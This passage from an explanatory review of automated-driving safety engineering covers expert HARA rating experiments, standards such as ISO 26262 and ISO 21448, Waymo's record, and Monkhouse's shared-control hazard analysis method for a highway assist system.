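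MISRA notes that no single organisation is responsible for checking this, and expects that to continue. It considers formal contracts between all the organisations impractical and recommends that each write down its important assumptions about the others. That would help, but somebody would still have to compare the documents. MISRA had no plans to take the work further, and this concern is the least well addressed of those the workshop raised in this area.

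### Twelve experts rate a driverless pod

Participants also doubted that HARA would remain as effective for more complex systems (theme 15). In their scoring-rules experiment, Khastgir and colleagues tested how consistently experts apply HARA. They divided 12 people with experience of automotive functional safety, from North America and Europe, into three groups of four.

The experts rated two hazardous events involving a small driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h and no steering wheel or pedals. In one, the pod drove into a pedestrian or cyclist, and in the other, it braked when it should not have. The experts worked in four 25-minute rounds and received rules for scoring severity and controllability before the third. The researchers changed the groups after the first and third rounds.

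| Round | Rules provided | Pod hits pedestrian or cyclist | Pod brakes unexpectedly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | ASIL A, B and C | QM, ASIL A and B |
| 2 | No | QM, ASIL C and C | QM, ASIL A and A |
| 3 | Yes | Three different ratings, up to two levels apart | Three different ratings, up to two levels apart |
| 4 | Yes | Still up to two levels apart | ASIL A from all three groups |

In the second round, one group thought ordinary quality management was enough for the hazard of a pod running into someone, while the other two chose ASIL C. The rules did not produce immediate agreement, and controllability ratings varied more with the rules than without them. The researchers expected everyone to choose E4 for exposure, so they had not written rules for it, but the experts disagreed about exposure too.

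All three groups rated unexpected braking ASIL A, but their agreement was partly a coincidence. Two groups rated severity S1 and the third rated it S2. Since the severity, exposure and controllability scores must total 7 for ASIL A, the third group must have given exposure and controllability a lower combined score than the other two did.

By then the experts had also discussed the same two events four times, so practice may have helped as much as the rules. Three groups are too few to separate the two effects. The experiment is good reason to distrust a single team's rating, but only weak evidence that rules solve the problem.

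### Too many situations to test

Theme 4 was the difficulty of checking automated systems across many uses and in a complex test environment. If a road scene has ten features with five possible values each, there are 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, combinations, not counting how other road users might move.

Accumulating trouble-free miles is also a slow way to show that a car is safe. A company that wants 95% confidence that its cars cause a certain kind of serious crash less than once per 100 million miles needs about 300 million miles without such a crash, assuming that the risk stays constant. A major software update may undermine that assumption, because the earlier miles tested the old software.

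Learning systems, the subject of theme 1, make the task harder still. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers train such a system on data and do not define its objectives directly. The developers may have no precise written description of a pedestrian to check the system against.

Participants asked for a structured approach that combined several layers and methods of testing (theme 5), and later standards broadly follow this advice. UL 4600, which the US safety organisation UL first published in 2020, applies to autonomous products in general. Like ISO 21448, it sets goals and leaves developers to argue that they have met them. This makes sense for new technology, but it relies heavily on the judgement of whoever assesses the argument.

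ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), deals mainly with machine learning. It covers inadequate outputs from AI components as well as design errors and random hardware faults, and gives developers guidance on data, system design, testing and evidence. ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), covers whole Level 3 and Level 4 systems from design to operation on the road.

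McDermid, Habli and their York colleagues argue in the 2024 paper that existing safety processes still apply to autonomous systems but that engineers must add to them. Engineers should still look for single failures that could cause an accident, for example. The York team adds one method for the whole autonomous system and another, called AMLAS, for its machine-learning components. In AMLAS, developers define what the component must do, check the training data, and test the component on data they did not use in development and then in the real system.

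The whole-system method includes a step for vehicles that leave their intended conditions when handing control to a person would be impractical or unethical. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues updated the method in July 2026 in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*. Researchers outside the York team have used AMLAS on an emergency braking system meant to protect pedestrians. However, McDermid and colleagues admit that neither their approach nor the standards specify exactly how much evidence is enough.

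ISO 26262 is not expanding to cover all this. In late 2026 the 2018 edition is still current, and the third edition has reached only a second working draft, which closed for comments in March. The draft scope in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* is still hazards from malfunctioning behaviour. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7* explicitly excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a system works when nothing has failed. UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) forecast publication in 2027, which now looks optimistic.

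The newer documents are changing too. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 remains in force, but work on a draft of its successor, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, began in July 2026. ISO has also marked ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/TS 5083 for revision.

### Waymo's record

Waymo's driverless taxis are a practical test of these worries. On 11 November 2026 California barred them from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted, and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Its cars kept running on city streets, where they provide more than half a million rides a week.

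Fortune (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, also reported Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Although Waymo made the comparison itself, the difference and the mileage are both large enough to make it strong evidence against any claim that a car must be more dangerous without a driver to take over.

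The workshop's participants did not go that far. They worried about finding unusual hazards and demonstrating safety in advance, and vehicles with a low average crash rate can still behave badly in a rare situation. The mileage is also less conclusive for the rarest accidents. Even if no accidents of a particular kind had occurred, 270 million miles would fall slightly short of the 300 million in the earlier calculation.

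A car could enter a closed road because a component failed, its software misinterpreted the scene, or nobody had sent it notice of the closure. ISO 26262 covers the first possibility and ISO 21448 the second. The third could also involve the highway authority, the contractor and the map supplier. Establishing what happened in California would require a technical investigation.

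## The analysis method that followed and the paper's influence

The 2017 paper's clearest influence is on the doctoral research of its lead author, Monkhouse. In response to the problems raised at the workshop, she developed a model of vehicle control, a hazard analysis method that uses the model, and a template for part of a safety case.

She studies what she calls shared control, a broader term than shared driving because it also covers handovers at Level 3 and people stepping in to help a Level 4 vehicle.

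### A model with two drivers

The MISRA diagram that Monkhouse showed the workshop represents driving as a loop. The driver observes the traffic and works the controls, the car responds, and the driver adjusts. One box, labelled "driver control", covers everything the driver does. Engineers could leave that box unexplained because they all knew how to drive. Once software does some of the driving, they have to specify what happens inside the box and whether the driver or the software does each part.

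Monkhouse first tried splitting the box in two, one half for the human and one for the machine. The diagram became too complicated, but the attempt showed her how differently the two perceive the same road. Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid (2020), in *An Enhanced Vehicle Control Model for Highly Automated Driving Safety*, instead replaced the box with three layers from a 1985 model of human driving by John Michon:

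- Strategy covers planning, such as choosing a route or slowing down for bad weather.
- Manoeuvring covers tasks that take a few seconds, such as following another car or avoiding an obstacle.
- Control covers steering, accelerating and braking, with adjustments every few milliseconds.

The human, the machine or both can work in any layer. The human builds a picture of the surroundings from sight and hearing, and the machine builds one from cameras and radar. The model includes a step that compares each picture with new input. A large mismatch prompts a change of decision, often in a higher layer. For example, a driver who has been steering out of habit starts thinking about steering when the car slides on ice.

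The driver and the car may notice a problem at different times. If a car in the next lane starts to drift across, an attentive driver often sees it coming and slows down early, while adaptive cruise control may not react until the other car is well into the lane. Monkhouse's 2020 blog post for the University of York, *Controllability in a highly automated driving context*, also describes reflections that confuse a radar and graffiti that stops a camera from reading a speed sign. The driver may not realise that the car has missed something, and so may not step in.

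The model is less realistic about how people pay attention. It relies on a theory in which a driver perceives things, understands them and then predicts what will happen. Monkhouse acknowledges a known objection to this theory. Experienced drivers often arrive safely with no memory of the journey, and the theory would wrongly count them as unaware of their surroundings.

### Finding the hazards in a highway assist system

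Monkhouse's hazard analysis is a version of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which analysts look for hazards in unsafe control actions and interactions as well as in broken parts. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of a system, then ask when each command could be dangerous.

Diagrams of a system that includes a person usually put that person at the top, as a supervisor. Monkhouse and Ward (2024), in *A Hazard Analysis Approach for Automated Driving Shared Control*, argue that this may suit an industrial plant but does not suit a car. A driver can be turning the steering wheel at the same moment as the lane-keeping system, so the diagram has to show both at the level where the car is steered.

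The thesis demonstrates the method on Alfa Romeo's Highway Assist System, a Level 2 feature that combines adaptive cruise control with lane centring. The driver switches it on with a button, holds the wheel lightly and can override the system at any time.

The first step is to list the possible losses and hazards, such as hitting an object or braking too sharply for the car behind. The analysts then go through a list of driving tasks and record who performs each one, who monitors it and who is responsible for safety. At Level 2 the driver is responsible for safety throughout, but the other two columns vary. These are the main entries from the thesis's full case study:

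| Driving task | Who performs it | Who monitors it |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain speed | Car | Car |
| Stay in lane | Car | Both |
| Follow other vehicles | Car | Both |
| Avoid obstacles | Car | Both |
| Decide right of way | Both | Driver |
| Comply with road rules | Both | Driver |
| Watch the wider surroundings | Driver | Driver |

Even Monkhouse, who invented the method, found this hard to do consistently. The chapter that introduces the example describes avoiding obstacles as mainly the driver's job, but the case study assigns it to the car. A driver could easily be confused about who is responsible, too.

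In the second step, the analysts redraw the three-layer model as an STPA diagram and add these tasks to it. The diagram shows which commands both the driver and the car can give. For highway assist, these are a change in steering and a change in speed, and the rest of the analysis focuses on them.

The third step is to ask when each command would be unsafe. STPA's standard prompts cover commands that are missing, given when they should not be, given at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or that last too long or stop too soon. Monkhouse applies the prompts to each task separately and also looks for tasks that conflict. She finds 18 unsafe control actions, eight involving steering and ten involving slowing down.

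One of the 18 is a conflict between staying in lane and avoiding obstacles. Something large falls off the vehicle ahead and the driver tries to steer round it, while the system keeps steering the car back to the middle of the lane.

The fourth step is to work out how that could happen. Analysts using ordinary STPA ask whether the controller or its information was wrong, and whether the car failed to carry out a command properly. Monkhouse also asks whether the driver or the machine misunderstood the situation, chose the wrong response or took too long. She based these questions on Megan France's 2017 master's thesis at MIT and on research into how people and machines work together.

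The questions produce several explanations for the steering conflict. A fault might stop the system from switching off. The driver might steer too gently to override the system, which then immediately corrects the movement, or might feel the wheel pushing back and stop steering. In the last two cases, nothing is broken, and the driver has seen the danger and started to respond correctly.

The analysts then change the design. Monkhouse requires that the system cancel once the driver turns the wheel far enough or fast enough, and that it stop steering within a set number of milliseconds.

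A hypothetical example shows why the time limit matters. Suppose the driver has two seconds to move the car 1.8 metres sideways and straighten up. If the car accelerates sideways at a constant rate for the first half of the manoeuvre and at the same rate in the opposite direction for the second half, that rate must be 4 × 1.8 ÷ 2² = 1.8 metres per second squared. If the system cancels out the driver's steering for the first half second, only 1.5 seconds remain and the rate rises to 4 × 1.8 ÷ 1.5² = 3.2 metres per second squared, which may be too much for a slippery road.

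Monkhouse's analysis also finds that making the system very easy to override would create a different hazard. The driver nudges the wheel by accident, the system treats this as an override and switches off, and the car drifts out of its lane. She proposes specifying how large and how long an override must be, and making it obvious whether the system is steering.

The thesis leaves the actual limits blank, so the hardest part of the design remains to be done. One of its requirements also needs rewording. Under it, the system must stop within a set time of any steering, braking or accelerating by the driver, but there is no minimum size for these inputs, so an accidental nudge would count.

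Other requirements from the same analysis are more straightforward. If the driver and the system both steer in the same direction, the combined movement could make the car unstable, so the driver must not be able to turn off stability control while highway assist is on. Monkhouse also makes the system unavailable below 4°C, a blunt way to reduce the risk from icy roads.

### Turning the analysis into a safety case

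Monkhouse's safety case template organises the results into an argument. Its main claim is that shared control will not cause accidents while the feature is in use, and three further claims support it:

- The analysis has found all the unsafe control actions and the ways they could arise.
- The safety requirements deal with them.
- Tests show that the car behaves safely in those situations.

For the steering conflict, the evidence would include the record of the analysis, the requirement to cancel, and a test in which someone steers gently round an obstacle. The template covers only shared control, so it would form one part of a larger safety case. In the four-state SOTIF argument that Monkhouse co-wrote, the template would help support the claim that the feature is safe while driving inside its intended conditions, and would also help with handovers.

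The word "all" in the first supporting claim is hard to justify. Engineers can check that they have dealt with every scenario on their list, but the requirements and tests will not reveal a scenario that nobody thought of. The argument is therefore much stronger if the method finds hazards that other methods miss.

### What the evaluation found

Monkhouse tried the model on features from Level 1 to Level 4. These included adaptive cruise control, highway assist, automated lane keeping under UN Regulation No. 157, and Selenium, a self-driving system made by the British company Oxbotica. The model could represent all of them, but she had to add tasks to her list, such as handing over control and knowing when to use the automation.

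Her lane keeping study began with the regulation, where she counted at least five clauses on whether the driver is available and aware, and 19 on the transfer of control. She then sensibly suggested adding time to the regulation's normal ten-second minimum for handovers in difficult conditions, because taking over on a busy multi-lane road is harder than on a quiet straight one.

To find out whether her method uncovered more hazards than others, Monkhouse compared her highway assist analysis with NHTSA's study of lane centring. She had identified a risk that a car might follow old, erased lane markings through roadworks, and she found nothing comparable in the NHTSA study. She was also surprised that its list of hazards did not include loss of vehicle stability, which she considered a critical omission.

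But she acknowledges that the comparison was not a fair test. NHTSA had deliberately limited its study to malfunctions, so it had no reason to look for misleading road markings. It also examined lane centring in general, whereas she examined a complete feature that controls speed as well. Her experience may have helped her as much as the method did. Her model also could not show in detail how the steering, brakes and differential coordinate.

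There is slightly better evidence that the method saves time. Monkhouse's highway assist diagram has nine control actions, while NHTSA's has more than 20 for lane centring alone. She estimates that the longer list means about 60% more work, though it has more than twice as many actions. A shorter list is useful only if it omits nothing important, which the comparison could not establish.

At Oxbotica, Monkhouse ran a workshop with the engineers developing Selenium. They liked the three layers, which matched how they already thought about a self-driving system, and said the model "helps keep the human inside the control loop". They did not have time to apply the whole method. When individual engineers filled in the table of responsibilities for their own product, their answers differed. Monkhouse could not tell whether the method was unclear or some engineers knew the system better than others.

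The disagreement may be one of the most useful results of the session. If a system's designers disagree about who is responsible for what, they should settle this before asking a driver or remote operator to rely on the system.

Oxbotica's principal validation engineer found the overall safety case structure realistic, but thought that separating shared-control requirements from the rest was somewhat artificial and that the section on testing lacked the detail a company would need. Some of the most enthusiastic comments in the thesis come from a safety expert who had already co-written the SOTIF paper with Monkhouse, so they carry less weight than an independent reviewer's would.

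Monkhouse calls the method a proof of concept because she did most of the analysis herself, and no design team had tested it fully on a production vehicle. She could not separate the method's benefits from the effects of her 25 years in the industry. She suggests giving the same product to different teams, some using ordinary STPA and some using her version, and comparing the results. That would be a much better test, particularly with several teams using each version, because two groups of experts can disagree even when they use the same method.

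When Monkhouse finished the thesis in 2022, Oxbotica's engineers were still using the method to study how a remote operator would interact with Selenium, and a colleague at HORIBA MIRA was using the model to organise hazard data for a vehicle manufacturer.

### How another team used the 2017 paper

Researchers outside the original group cited the 2017 paper. Eight researchers at KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, first presented *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* at a conference in 2018. It cites the 2017 paper twice, each time alongside two other sources. The first citation supports a remark that functional safety standards have limitations at higher levels of automation. The second supports the point that a system with limited performance may fail to detect something even without a fault.

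The KTH researchers used the paper as background for a quite different proposal, an automated vehicle with two control channels. One channel handles normal driving, and a simpler one watches for serious errors. If the first channel fails, the second takes over and brings the vehicle to a safe stop. This design addresses the workshop's concern about systems that switch off and rely on a driver, but the researchers do not credit the workshop with the idea where they cite the paper.

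They also give their own reason why a HARA struggles with performance limits. The analysis treats a fault as independent of the driving situation. This suits a steering motor, which might fail on any road, but a camera that cannot cope with low sun fails only when the sun is low. A driver who often meets low sun will therefore often meet the hazard, so engineers cannot treat the two as independent.

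Changes in the standards are harder to connect to the paper. ISO 21448 addresses some of the workshop's concerns, but people were discussing SOTIF before the workshop. Ward and colleagues had already proposed a single safety argument covering SOTIF, reliability, cyber security and human-machine interaction, because a decision about one can affect the others.

Monkhouse had a route into industry guidance through MISRA, whose safety case group discussed her list of driving tasks in March 2022. Members thought the list could help describe the wider duties that automation takes over from a driver, such as anticipating what other people will do. This is evidence of interest in her later research, but it does not show that the 2017 paper changed a standard.

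### Others who saw the same problems

In *Functional Safety of Automated Driving Systems*, Martin, Tschabuschnig and colleagues (2017) used engineering analysis to address much the same question as the workshop. They found that at lower levels of automation, the safe response to a fault is for the driver to take full control, but at the highest level they considered, the system has to keep control itself. They also pointed out that ISO 26262 covers less than aviation's safety rules, for example on how a system should warn its operator and help them react correctly.

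This makes the 2017 paper less original but its conclusions more believable, because these engineers reached a similar answer without the workshop's briefing.

In *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems* (2018), Porter, Habli, Monkhouse and a fourth author took up a related concern, asking whether engineers and users are still morally responsible for a system when they have less control over it. Its 11 references do not include the 2017 paper, so it is safer to treat this as parallel work by some of the same people.

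Their argument starts from the idea that people deserve blame only for things they have some control over. Engineers can lose one kind of control when a system learns new behaviour, because they no longer determine what it is able to do. They can lose a second kind when they are unable to understand how the system reaches its decisions. In the paper's example of a self-driving car, engineers exercise the first kind by giving the car the ability to overtake, and the second by understanding how it will use that ability.

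Porter and colleagues are particularly worried about approving vehicles by type. Regulators can normally test one example of a new model and assume that the rest will behave the same way. If each car continues to learn from its own journeys, that assumption fails, and it becomes hard to tell a design mistake from something the car has learned. A manufacturer could avoid much of this problem by giving every car the same fixed software, but its engineers might still not understand why the software makes a particular choice.

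However, a person who doesn't know that something is dangerous can still deserve blame if they failed to take reasonable care to find out. The paper argues that engineers have a duty to look for hazards in advance, and Monkhouse's method gives them one way to do that.

In her thesis, she uses "responsibility" only for the role assigned to a person or machine, and leaves moral and legal responsibility aside. Her table of responsibilities therefore does not settle who is to blame after an accident. If the driver in the highway assist example steers too gently to override the system, the table shows that keeping the car safe was the driver's job. To decide whether the driver deserves blame, an investigator would also have to ask whether anyone had explained how hard to turn the wheel.
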